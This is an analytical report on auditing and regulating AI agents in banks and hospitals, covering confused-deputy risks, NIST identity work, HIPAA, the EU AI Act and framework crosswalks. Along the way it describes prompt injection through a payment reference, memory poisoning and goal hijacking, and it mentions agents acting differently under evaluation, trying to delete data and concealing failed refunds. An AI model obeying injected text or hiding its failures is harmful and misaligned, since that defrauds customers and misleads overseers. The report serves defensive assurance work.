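Access controls rest on the assumption that someone who logs in with their own credentials and uses a permission they hold probably means to do what they are doing. This usually holds for employees, but an agent can break the assumption without any fault in the login. Suppose a fraudster writes a payment reference that gets a bank's agent to send a $500 refund, and the bank has set no cap on refunds. The agent uses its own current credential, the latest access review lists its refund permission as approved, the connection is encrypted, and the log shows an approved agent issuing a refund while serving a customer. All the evidence for an access audit is in order, even though the bank has sent money to a fraudster.

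Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets a trusted program to use its authority for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. Because a trusted agent carried out the actions, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. EchoLeak worked in much the same way, with Copilot using its access to the user's files on a stranger's behalf.

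Sampling doesn't help much either. If injected instructions caused one refund in a thousand and an auditor examined 25 refunds at random, the sample would have about a 2.5% chance (1 − 0.999²⁵) of including at least one of them. Even then, the auditor might not recognise it, because its record would look like the others.

The problem is worse when an agent uses a person's login. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops digital identity standards, warns that every log and compliance report then shows the agent's actions as the person's. Its members report AI agents in insurance that decide claims under human adjusters' accounts. Besides hiding an attack, this would prevent an assessor from comparing the agent's decisions across groups to test for discrimination, because the assessor could not tell them from the adjusters'.

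NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to the user or system that operates it, and short-lived credentials with few permissions. The allied agencies also say that systems should check an agent's authority at every request. In one of their scenarios, this would have stopped an attacker from using a customer-support agent, which kept relying on permission checks from start-up, to reach agents that handle billing and refunds.

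It would not necessarily have stopped the $500 refund, since the bank's agent was allowed to issue refunds at that moment. Newer methods described in the NIST post allow narrower permissions. In principle, the bank could authorise only one refund of $35 to one account. This works only if ordinary software takes the amount and recipient from the original fee. If the model fills them in, the fraudster's text can determine both.

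An agent that keeps asking for permission could train its users to approve requests just to make the prompts stop. The NIST post compares this with an attack in which criminals send a user repeated login prompts until the user approves one. An audit that counts approvals as evidence of oversight should therefore also check how quickly people gave them and how often they refused. The agent could also ask users for a password, which would let it act under their names.

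### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI through overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay is a set of controls tailored from a standard baseline for a particular use. An overlay for agents would give auditors a specified list of controls from a catalogue they already know, which the AI Risk Management Framework doesn't provide.

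NIST's lists of security controls for AI agents, which it calls overlays, are still only proposals. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, an August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for five uses, including single agents and groups of agents. The only draft outline, from January 2026, covers predictive AI, such as a model that scores loan applications. In October, NIST renamed the project after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays would protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, so even when finished they would probably do little about discrimination.

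A separate programme, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), covers agents specifically. It combines voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, work on open protocols that let agents operate together, and research on identity and security. The guidelines could also affect companies that don't choose to adopt them, since the law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects such standards to influence purchasing requirements and supervisors' actions. Pillsbury also notes that NIST planned listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption, including in finance.

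Identity is the most advanced part of this work, though NIST is still settling basic questions. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. They also asked how to keep tamper-proof records of an agent's actions and intent, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection.

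Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. The August post drew on them, and Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The planned result is a practical guide with a worked example built from commercial products. The guide will start with agents that companies use internally for tasks such as office work, security and software development. It may not cover public-facing agents, such as the bank's customer-service agent, until a later version.

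NIST (2026) has also revised its taxonomy of attacks to focus on agents. It published the draft on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. The taxonomy gives assessors common names for attacks and defences but doesn't specify which ones a company must test.

### Extending old frameworks or writing new ones

The case for keeping the existing frameworks is that agents are software that runs on ordinary computers, logs in to ordinary systems and is subject to the usual mistakes. The allied agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their established frameworks instead of treating it as a separate discipline, and NIST argued in its August post that most identity problems with agents are decades old. The incidents offer considerable support for this view. Sears Home Services left its databases without access control, and Meta's software failed to compare two email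 addresses. A company with limited money might prevent more harm by applying the controls it already has than by paying for another certificate.

This argument holds only if the existing audits cover the agent itself, including its instructions, memory, tools and model version, as well as the servers it runs on. The access review would have to list agents as users in their own right. Someone would also have to test the agent with attacks under CC4.1 or control 8.29, because a review of its permissions can't show how it responds to hostile text.

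Those who want new tests argue that limiting permissions solves only part of the problem. One reader of NIST's post objected that "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." Several other commenters made related points. Some of them sell products that promise to fill the gap, as does at least one person who thinks the problems are old. The objection is sound regardless, as the $500 refund shows.

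The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that monitoring agents one at a time cannot detect behaviour that comes from their interaction. Its example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where interacting agents founded a "religion", hired people and created malware, although no designer had intended it. Moltbook is very different from an enterprise system, but the allied agencies describe a plausible office equivalent. In their scenario, agents that plan, search and act keep handing unclear tasks to one another until the system strains, and then accept one another's false outputs as true. An audit that passed each agent separately could miss this problem.

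The agencies that want AI security kept inside existing frameworks also call for tests designed for agents. The two camps mostly disagree about whether such tests should be a separate standard or an addition to an audit that companies already undergo. The agencies say that current evaluation results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real use, and that an agent given the same prompt twice may act differently. Agents may also behave differently during evaluations.

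For prompt injection and jailbreaks, adding attack tests to SOC 2 would be enough if they were compulsory. At present, a company writes its own SOC 2 controls, so it can omit these tests and still get a clean report. A buyer would notice only by reading the description of the auditor's tests. A separate agent standard makes the tests harder to omit, but it also makes the company pay twice for the same access reviews.

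Security auditors have no criterion that lets them request refund rates by group to check for discrimination. A bank that wants an outside opinion on these rates has to commission one under an AI framework or as a separate study, and has to decide for itself how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

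## What bank and health-care rules already require

Banks and health-care providers have legal duties that apply when they use an AI agent, whatever certificates its seller holds. Some of these duties already require access limits, logs and supplier checks, so the matching controls in an agent standard add little for a company that complies. The bank or hospital must fulfil other duties itself, such as a bank's duty to tell applicants why it refused them a loan.

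### Model risk management in banks

Banks have long used statistical models to score loan applicants and detect fraud, and a faulty model can lead to thousands of bad decisions before anyone notices. To prevent this, a bank keeps an inventory that records each model's purpose, owner and known limits. People who did not build the model validate it by checking whether its method is sound and whether its predictions came true. The bank then monitors the model, because its predictions may become less accurate as borrowers change.

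A validator can check a loan model by comparing its predicted default rate, say 3%, with the actual rate, say 5%. The refund agent makes no such prediction, so to validate it, someone outside the team that built it would have to replay past conversations, work out the right refund in each and count the errors.

US regulators don't expect this of agents under their main guidance on models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced a framework that had governed model risk since 2011, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that turns data into quantitative estimates. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing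 quickly. If the refund agent consults a statistical fraud score before paying, the guidance covers the score but not the agent that acts on it.

The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Orrick points out that the agencies can still act on legal violations and unsafe practices. According to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, a bank's existing governance practices should also inform its controls for generative and agentic AI.

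The OCC (2026) has separately given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI. The framework covers agents, including those used for credit decisions, payments and customer service. Its sixteen components include permitted uses, human controls, privacy, vendor risk, testing and independent challenge. One component extends model risk management to these systems, so examiners could ask a bank about validating its agent even though the April guidance doesn't apply to the agent.

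State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published similar material for examiners, with questions, documents and risk tiers they may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Federal examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Some state attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving AI agents out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

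In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk, in effect since May 2024, apply to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. The principles' definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, which could cover an agent's written answers. An international bank might therefore have to list the same agent in its British model inventory but not its American one.

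### Brokers and the Treasury-linked framework

In a 2024 notice, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, reminded firms that their existing duties, including supervision, apply when they use generative AI. It has not written a separate rulebook for AI. In its 2026 annual oversight report, FINRA warns that AI agents may exceed their authority, take steps that are hard to trace, or lack knowledge of the field. It suggests that firms consider where to involve a person and how to track an agent's actions.

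Those suggestions create no new duty, but brokers already have a strict one. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest, a broker who recommends an investment to a retail customer must reasonably believe that it is in that customer's best interest. This rule addresses unsuitable advice more directly than AIUC-1's restrictions on high-risk recommendations. If an agent's advice hardly took income into account, as happened with GPT-4o in Ross and Lo's test, the broker using it would have trouble showing a reasonable basis for the recommendations.

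The US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework for the whole sector, in February 2026. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry non-profit, developed it with more than a hundred financial institutions. The framework adapts NIST's broader framework into 230 control objectives. An institution first answers a questionnaire that places it at one of four stages of AI adoption, and more of the objectives apply at the later stages. AIUC-1 has only 51 requirements, partly because it covers a particular agent rather than a whole institution's use of AI.

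### Fair lending, customer data and suppliers

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating in any aspect of a credit transaction on grounds such as race, sex, age or marital status. Refunding a credit-card fee could fall under the Act, but refunding a fee on an ordinary current account probably would not, because the bank isn't extending credit.

A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific reasons or explain how to request them. A general certificate does not satisfy this requirement, because the requirement applies to each individual decision. If an agent refused the loan, the lender could not rely on the agent's own explanation and would need a record of the data and rules that actually led to the refusal.

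The law on unequal outcomes is less settled. The OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact in July 2025, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact claims from the regulation that implements the Act. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and states can enforce their own laws. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts's attorney general, including one that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A bank therefore still has reason to compare outcomes between groups, even if its federal examiner no longer checks for disparate impact.

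Duties on customer data overlap most with audit standards. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, bank regulators require banks to have a written security programme with a risk assessment, access controls, tests and a plan for incidents. Banks must also choose service providers carefully, bind them by contract and, where the risk warrants it, monitor them. AIUC-1's E006 calls for similar checks on the companies that supply an agent's model. A bank seeking certification for a refund agent it built itself would largely repeat supplier checks it already had to make.

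Incident reporting is harder to cover with a certificate. Banks must notify their regulator of a serious breach within 36 hours of determining that a qualifying incident has occurred (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). The rule applies to serious disruption of the bank's services, so an agent that showed one customer another's balance would probably not trigger it, although the bank might have to notify the affected customer. AIUC-1's E001 calls for a plan that names whom to notify, which helps a bank meet the deadline, but the bank still has to send the notice.

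A bank remains responsible for an agent it buys. For models under the April guidance, the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor says banks should understand vendors' products as far as possible, monitor their performance and document any customisation. Separate US guidance from 2023 covers all suppliers, from planning and due diligence to ending the contract. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act goes further and, since January 2025, has required financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. For critical functions, those contracts must include audit rights, and the firm must plan how to leave the supplier.

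### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The Financial Stability Board published its draft practices on 10 June 2026 and a final version on 15 October. Four of the twelve practices cover governance of the whole organisation, and the other eight cover managing AI systems from selection to retirement. The Board's consultation report states that the practices are voluntary and that following them does not release a firm from local law. Supervisors may still come to use them to judge whether firms meet existing obligations, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*.

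The final version is stricter about agents. The Board recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must get human approval, and that they oversee higher-risk uses more closely (The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026)). For example, a bank might require approval for any refund that is above $50 or goes to a new account. The Board also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may pursue goals in unexpected ways.

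One of the Board's case studies supports this caution. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that testers at a large life insurer manipulated agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found the problem in testing, where an attempted deletion does little harm.

AIUC's response to the draft maps AIUC-1 controls to all twelve practices. AIUC calls the mapping illustrative and says AIUC-1 doesn't replace a bank's own governance, risk assessment or legal duties. The table summarises the mapping and adds, in the last column, an important part of each practice that the listed evidence would not be enough to confirm.

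| Practice | Evidence from AIUC-1, according to AIUC | What the bank still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | Risk list, change approvals, acceptable-use policy | Whether the agent fits the bank's strategy |
| 2. Governance and accountability | Change approvals, failure plans, logs | Who in the bank can challenge or stop the project |
| 3. AI risk management | Risk list, tests before launch, logs | How the agent fits into the bank's overall risk framework |
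| 4. Organisational adaptability | Internal reviews, recurring tests, annual reassessment | Whether staff have the necessary skills |
| 5. Risk assessment | Risk list, tests, scoping by the agent's capabilities | How badly a failure would hurt this bank |
| 6. Technology selection | Supplier checks, tests, approval of model changes | Whether a simpler tool would do |
| 7. Data governance | Data policies, access limits, separation of customers, secure storage | Whether the data is accurate and complete |
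| 8. Explainability and transparency | Citations, uncertainty labels, logs, disclosure of AI use | Why the agent made a particular decision |
| 9. Performance management | Attack tests, outside tests of answers and tool calls | What results are good enough |
| 10. Human oversight | Human review and approval, ways to intervene, execution records | When a person must approve an action |
| 11. Cyber and ICT security | Attack tests, access control, tool limits, breach plan | Joint exercises and information-sharing with others |
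| 12. Third-party risk management | Supplier checks, monitoring of outside access, outside tests | What to do if the supplier fails |

The human oversight row is the weakest because every control in it is optional or supplemental. A seller could earn a certificate without any of the evidence that AIUC lists for this practice, which is also the one the Board strengthened in October. A bank that relied on the certificate would have to ask which of these controls the seller had selected.

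The data governance row has a different gap. Its evidence covers only who may use data, where it is and how it is protected, not whether it is current. The refund agent could meet all of those controls with last year's terms loaded and still tell customers the wrong deadline. AIUC's hallucination tests might catch the error, but only if the tester compared the answers with the current terms.

The final practices on suppliers include concentration and business continuity. E006 covers data handling, security and compliance, but not what happens if the company behind the model withdraws it. A withdrawal would matter to the bank even if the agent had no security flaw.

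The Board's draft also separates an AI system's importance to the institution from its risk. FStech's *FSB urges financial institutions to impose strict controls on AI deployment* reports that an agent doing an unimportant task can still pose a high risk because of the data it can access. For example, an agent that books branch appointments could pose a high risk if it can read every customer's record.

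### Certifying a provider and assessing a deployment

AIUC distinguishes certification from "deployment-specific assurance", in which a competent, independent reviewer evaluates the controls on one configured system within its approved limits. It proposed that the Board say providers' certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

Suppose the refund agent's seller earns a certificate for a version with a $100 refund cap and two tools. The bank raises the cap to $1,000, adds a tool that changes customers' addresses and connects the agent to an older payment system. The certificate is still accurate for the version the assessor examined, but an attacker could use the bank's version to change an address and send a refund ten times as large, and nobody has tested that combination.

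AIUC suggests dividing the bank's own review among several groups. The team deploying the agent describes its purpose, limits, tests and remaining risks. A separate group challenges that description, including the test plan and the pass marks, and internal audit checks whether the controls are suitable and working. An outside assessor joins if the bank lacks the necessary skill, independence or access to evidence, or if the agent has substantial authority. The resulting document records the system examined, the findings, the conditions of approval and the person accountable for the decision.

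After a change to the agent, AIUC favours retesting only the affected parts if the bank can show that the rest hasn't changed. In the refund example, the new address tool would require fresh attack tests, but probably not another review of how the seller trains its staff.

Banks can reasonably object to the cost of this work, especially a small bank that buys the same agent as hundreds of others. The Board's draft discusses pooled audits, in which several institutions share an examination of one supplier. A pooled audit could cover the model, the seller's security and the standard tools once for all of them. Each bank would still have to check its own caps, permissions and documents, which is a much smaller job. A provider's certificate is also more informative if the bank runs the exact configuration the assessor tested.

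### Patient data under HIPAA

Health-care providers face the same division between product and deployment. In the United States, when a hospital's agent answers patients' messages, looks up test results and books appointments, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs the patient data it uses. HIPAA applies to most health-care providers, health plans and the companies that handle patient data for them. It generally doesn't cover a consumer chatbot that a patient chooses to use on their own, so a test result can lose HIPAA's protection when the patient pastes it into one.

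HIPAA's Privacy Rule limits how an organisation may use and disclose patient information. For many purposes, staff and software should use only the minimum necessary, so a billing agent shouldn't read a patient's full psychiatric history to check an invoice. This limit does not apply to disclosures to a provider for treatment, which gives a clinical agent more latitude. An assessor would therefore need to know what task the agent is doing each time it opens a record, as well as whether it has permission.

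The Security Rule requires a risk analysis, access controls and a way to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. AIUC-1's E015 partly duplicates the recording requirement, since it calls for logs of an agent's activity. A hospital that already logs which records its agent opens could use the same log for both if it added the agent's tool calls and answers.

A hospital must sign a business associate agreement with an outside company before that company's agent handles patient data on its behalf. The agreement sets out permitted uses of the data and requires the company to report breaches. A security certification cannot replace this agreement. After a breach of unsecured data, the hospital must notify affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must also promptly notify the federal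 government.

The US Department of Health and Human Services does not treat any private certificate as proof of compliance with HIPAA. But a 2021 law requires the department to consider, when it decides on penalties, whether an organisation had recognised security practices in place for the previous twelve months. A hospital with a HITRUST certificate might therefore face a smaller fine, but it would have the same duties.

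### Discrimination and medical advice

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025, a rule under this section has required providers and insurers to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their clinical decision tools use these traits as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the rule on gender identity but left this duty in place.

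A general certificate cannot satisfy the duty, because the duty depends on how the hospital uses the tool and lasts as long as the hospital uses it. A developer's fairness results could be evidence that the hospital made an effort, but the hospital would still need to ask whether the patients in the developer's tests resembled its own, and what to do if they did not.

The rule fits older software better than agents. A kidney-function formula with a field for race clearly uses race as an input. The hospital's agent may have no such field but respond differently depending on a patient's name or dialect. The general ban on discrimination still applies to the agent, but a hospital that searched only for fields labelled "race" or "sex" would overlook it.

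Whether the agent's advice makes it a medical device depends on its purpose and its audience. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for clinicians is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
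- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The agency now generally does not enforce its requirements for software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

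The exemption doesn't extend to software that advises patients. An agent that books appointments is an administrative tool, but one that tells a patient what probably caused a headache, or which drug to take, may be a medical device. Whether it is one depends partly on what the company claims about the product, and a disclaimer would matter little if the company's advertisements promised a diagnosis. If the FDA requires authorisation, a security or AI certificate can't substitute for it.

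The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance on responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies. The guidance is voluntary and has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. The two organisations announced that detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow.

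That certification is for health-care organisations, so it would examine how a hospital chooses and monitors its tools, which a product certificate does not cover. A well-run hospital could still use an agent that omits an important test. The element on safety reports could help with such errors. One hospital sees only its own cases, but a shared system might reveal that the same agent gave the same bad advice at twenty others.

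### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI more by its use than by its technology, so very different requirements can apply to two agents built on the same model. It classes as high-risk most systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, price life or health insurance for individuals, filter job applications, or triage emergency patients. The credit category excludes software that detects financial fraud. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is also high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. The refund agent fits none of these categories, but an agent that set credit limits would probably be high-risk.

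The Act's original text applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on an amendment moving these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The duty to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system still applies from 2 August 2026, including to the refund agent. AIUC-1's E016 calls for the same disclosure, so a seller that complies with EU law already has most of the evidence it needs.

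Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, keep technical documentation, design it for human oversight and test its accuracy and security. Developers of lending and hiring systems generally check their own compliance, while an outside body assesses most medical devices. Only standards that the EU has formally recognised for the Act can create a legal presumption that a system complies. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them, so a certificate for it does not create that presumption. European standards bodies have been writing separate standards for this purpose.

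Banks that use a high-risk system have duties of their own. They must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Before using AI to evaluate a person's creditworthiness, a bank must also assess how the system is likely to affect the fundamental rights of the people concerned, including which groups it could harm and how they can complain. The seller can supply test results for that assessment, but it doesn't know who the bank's customers are or what happens to applicants the bank turns down.

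## Comparisons of frameworks: measured overlap and gaps

A bank that already answers to security auditors, supervisors and the EU AI Act will want to know how much of a new standard its existing work covers. Crosswalks are meant to show this, often as a percentage. The figure depends heavily on how the crosswalk's maker counts, and it measures whether two texts address the same subjects, not whether an agent behaves well. OWASP's crosswalk of AIUC-1 found eight areas where the standard may need new or expanded requirements. It could not have found a gap on discrimination, because discrimination isn't on the OWASP list it uses.

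### How a crosswalk produces a percentage

The maker of a crosswalk chooses the units to compare (chapters, requirements or single controls), judges each pair as a full match, a partial match or no match, and counts the results. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compares a list of AI risks kept by Eticas, the audit company its authors work for, with the twelve risk areas in NIST's generative AI profile. It reports seven direct matches, four partial matches and one gap, intellectual property.

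| Counting rule | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Only direct matches count | 7 ÷ 12 | 58% |
| A partial match counts as half | (7 + 2) ÷ 12 | 75% |
| Any match counts | (7 + 4) ÷ 12 | 92% |

All three figures are for the same list on the same day. Counting a partial match as half is arbitrary, since a partial match could cover nearly all of a risk area or very little of it.

The choice of unit can matter even more. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) sorts ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act into eight broad domains, such as data governance and human oversight. Each framework has an entry in every domain, so counting by domain would give an overlap of 100%. Comparing ISO/IEC 42001's 38 controls with the Act's individual articles would almost certainly give a lower figure. Dhiman uses the domains to organise work, not to score anything, but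 a seller could easily use such a table to claim full coverage.

Measured overlap also depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose every entry in a ten-item risk list matches at least one of a standard's 51 requirements, but only 20 of those requirements match any risk. The standard then covers 100% of the list, while the list covers 39% of the standard. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that a table built from one's own categories can't show which categories are missing, because those have no row, so they also started from NIST's list and worked back to their own.

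Two people may judge the same pair differently even after the units and direction are settled. Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 pairs, each call 70 of them a match, and agree on 80 pairs. If each had chosen 70 matches at random, they would agree on about 58 pairs (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the 22 agreements above chance by the 42 possible above chance, which gives 0.52. Dhiman worked alone, and Eticas's auditors review their matches by hand. Neither paper reports how often a second reader agreed.

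The published matches suggest that agreement would be far from perfect. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say they avoid treating a harm and a control as strictly equivalent, because a harm is an outcome and a control is an activity. Yet they record an exact match between the risk of leaking personal data and AIUC-1's requirement to prevent such leaks. They also list the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring as a close match for unequal outcomes between groups, but elsewhere describe the ban as a distinct and narrower provision.

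A company can also arrive at different controls depending on which crosswalk it uses. Microsoft's table for NIST does not list ISO/IEC 42001's control on verification and validation as a match for security testing, but Dhiman's domain for robustness, accuracy and security includes the group of life-cycle controls that contains this control.

### OWASP's ten risks for agents

OWASP released its list of ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than a hundred researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers contributed, and the review board included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the ten risks and describes incidents for some. The middle column of the table below applies each risk to the bank's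 refund agent.

| Risk | What it could mean at the bank | Incident cited |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | A payment reference turns the agent towards a fraudster's refund | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses its approved refund tool destructively, paying the same fee back many times | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | A thief uses the agent's leaked credentials | – |
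| ASI04 Agentic supply-chain vulnerabilities | An outside look-up tool arrives with hidden instructions | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a program hidden in a customer's attachment | AutoGPT remote code execution |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | A false note that a customer has "pre-approved" refunds stays in the agent's memory | Gemini memory attack |
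| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message from the fraud-checking agent clears a payment | – |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One wrong fee list leads several agents to issue thousands of refunds | – |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a member of staff to approve a bad refund | – |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent conceals failed refunds and acts outside its task | Replit's coding agent |

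The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools. It makes ASI04 different from an ordinary supplier risk because an agent may pick up a new or altered component while running, after the bank has finished its supplier checks.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks on their list are not theoretical, but they name an incident for only six. One of those incidents, EchoLeak, has no known victims. The list is better evidence of what security specialists expect to go wrong than of how often those failures happen.

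### The gaps in AIUC-1

OWASP's crosswalk of 25 May 2026 maps AIUC-1 controls to the ten risks on OWASP's list. A company certified under AIUC-1 can look up which risks its controls address, and a company working from OWASP's list can look up related controls. The crosswalk's eight priority gaps centre on agent identity, runtime containment, architectural monitoring, supply-chain attestation and schema controls.

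Attestation here means evidence, often a digital signature, that a software component came from its stated source and nobody has altered it. It is unrelated to an accountant's attestation report. A schema is a fixed description of the form data must take. A schema for refunds might require a positive amount and a valid account number, so the software would reject a request containing a paragraph of text instead.

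AIUC's next release came seven weeks later, on 15 July. The table shows the wording in that release closest to each theme.

| Theme | Under "should" | Under "may" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Limits on the data an agent can reach (A003), but no identity for each agent | A unique, verifiable identity for each agent; no silent inheritance of another agent's permissions (A003) |
| Runtime containment | Limits on the services an agent can contact (B006) | Isolated environments; checks of each tool call against policy before it runs (B006) |
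| Architectural monitoring | Alerts when an agent exceeds its boundaries (B006); activity logs (E015) | Records of whole chains of actions, including tasks passed to other agents (E015) |
| Supply-chain attestation | Documented checks on model providers (E006) | Signed models and libraries (E004); integrity checks on models (B008) |
| Schema controls | Checks of tool-call inputs (D003) and of structured outputs (C006) | Schema checks on what goes into and comes out of tools connected through MCP (B008) |

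Whether the July release closed the gaps depends on whether optional wording counts. If it does, the release includes something on all five themes. If only the "should" controls count, schema controls are largely covered, containment and monitoring are partly covered, and agent identity and attestation are still gaps. Some of the optional wording may also predate the crosswalk, in which case OWASP had already seen it and still found a gap. The stricter count is the better guide for a buyer because a seller can earn the certificate without selecting the optional controls.

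Identity is the most surprising item to leave optional. On 22 July, a week after the release, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that every agent covered by an assessment should have a unique identity traceable to it. This was the first of eight outcomes it proposed for agents in finance. A shared login makes it hard to tell which agent issued a refund, so the filing's stricter position is the right one for the bank.

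The supplier checks in E006 don't fill the attestation gap either, because a bank couldn't use them to detect whether someone had altered the model file between the provider's server and the bank's. A signature check would detect such a change, but it wouldn't detect flaws already in the model when the provider signed it.

OWASP lists memory poisoning among the threats that AIUC-1's controls align with, but no control in the July text mentions an agent's memory. General controls could apply, such as attack tests under B001 or monitoring under B002. But an assessor could do both within single conversations, without checking whether the agent acts on a false note planted in its memory days earlier. In its own filing, AIUC includes memory in the system to be assessed and asks for protection against manipulation through it, so adding such a test to B001 would be a small change.

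### Why the list can't reveal a gap on discrimination

None of OWASP's ten risks (ASI01 to ASI10) covers unequal treatment. Suppose the refund agent turns down customers with foreign names more often than others. If no attacker is involved and the agent uses its own credentials and approved tools, stays in scope and hides nothing, no entry on the list describes the problem. If AIUC deleted every mention of bias from its standard, a new crosswalk to the same list would show no additional gap.

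A table by Galdon Clavell and colleagues compares eight of Eticas's risk categories with eighteen frameworks. OWASP's list matches only two of the eight, security and agentic AI. It has no match for bias or reliability, the categories closest to discrimination and incorrect advice.

The OWASP list has no match for privacy in that table either, although EchoLeak, its example of a hijacked goal, stole confidential data. OWASP sorts risks mainly by how an attack or failure works, while Eticas has a category for the resulting exposure of data. A reader who relied on the table could wrongly conclude that the OWASP list is irrelevant to data leaks.

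OWASP's list is meant to cover security, so this is not a defect. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* describes seven categories of agent risk, including discrimination. The concerns include feedback loops that amplify unequal treatment and a new kind of inequality, in which some people have access to better agents than others. The framework also covers misinformation that spreads when one agent reuses another's false output, which would count, at most, as a cascading failure under OWASP's list.

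A crosswalk between AIUC-1 and that framework would at least have a row for discrimination, though a row may not be enough to show gaps in coverage. In Eticas's table, AIUC-1 gets the top mark for bias and fairness, as does IEEE 7003, a standard devoted entirely to algorithmic bias. A framework gets this mark if it closely matches any one risk in the category. AIUC-1's core safeguard against bias is a content filter, which can't detect unequal refusals, so the two standards differ greatly despite their identical marks.

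### Coverage figures from vendors

Companies that sell security products and advice also make crosswalks. Sunglasses' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* compares the company's own product with the ten risks and reports that it covers six, partly covers one and does not cover three: communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents. Coverage is therefore 60%, 65% or 70%, depending on whether the partial match counts as zero, half or one.

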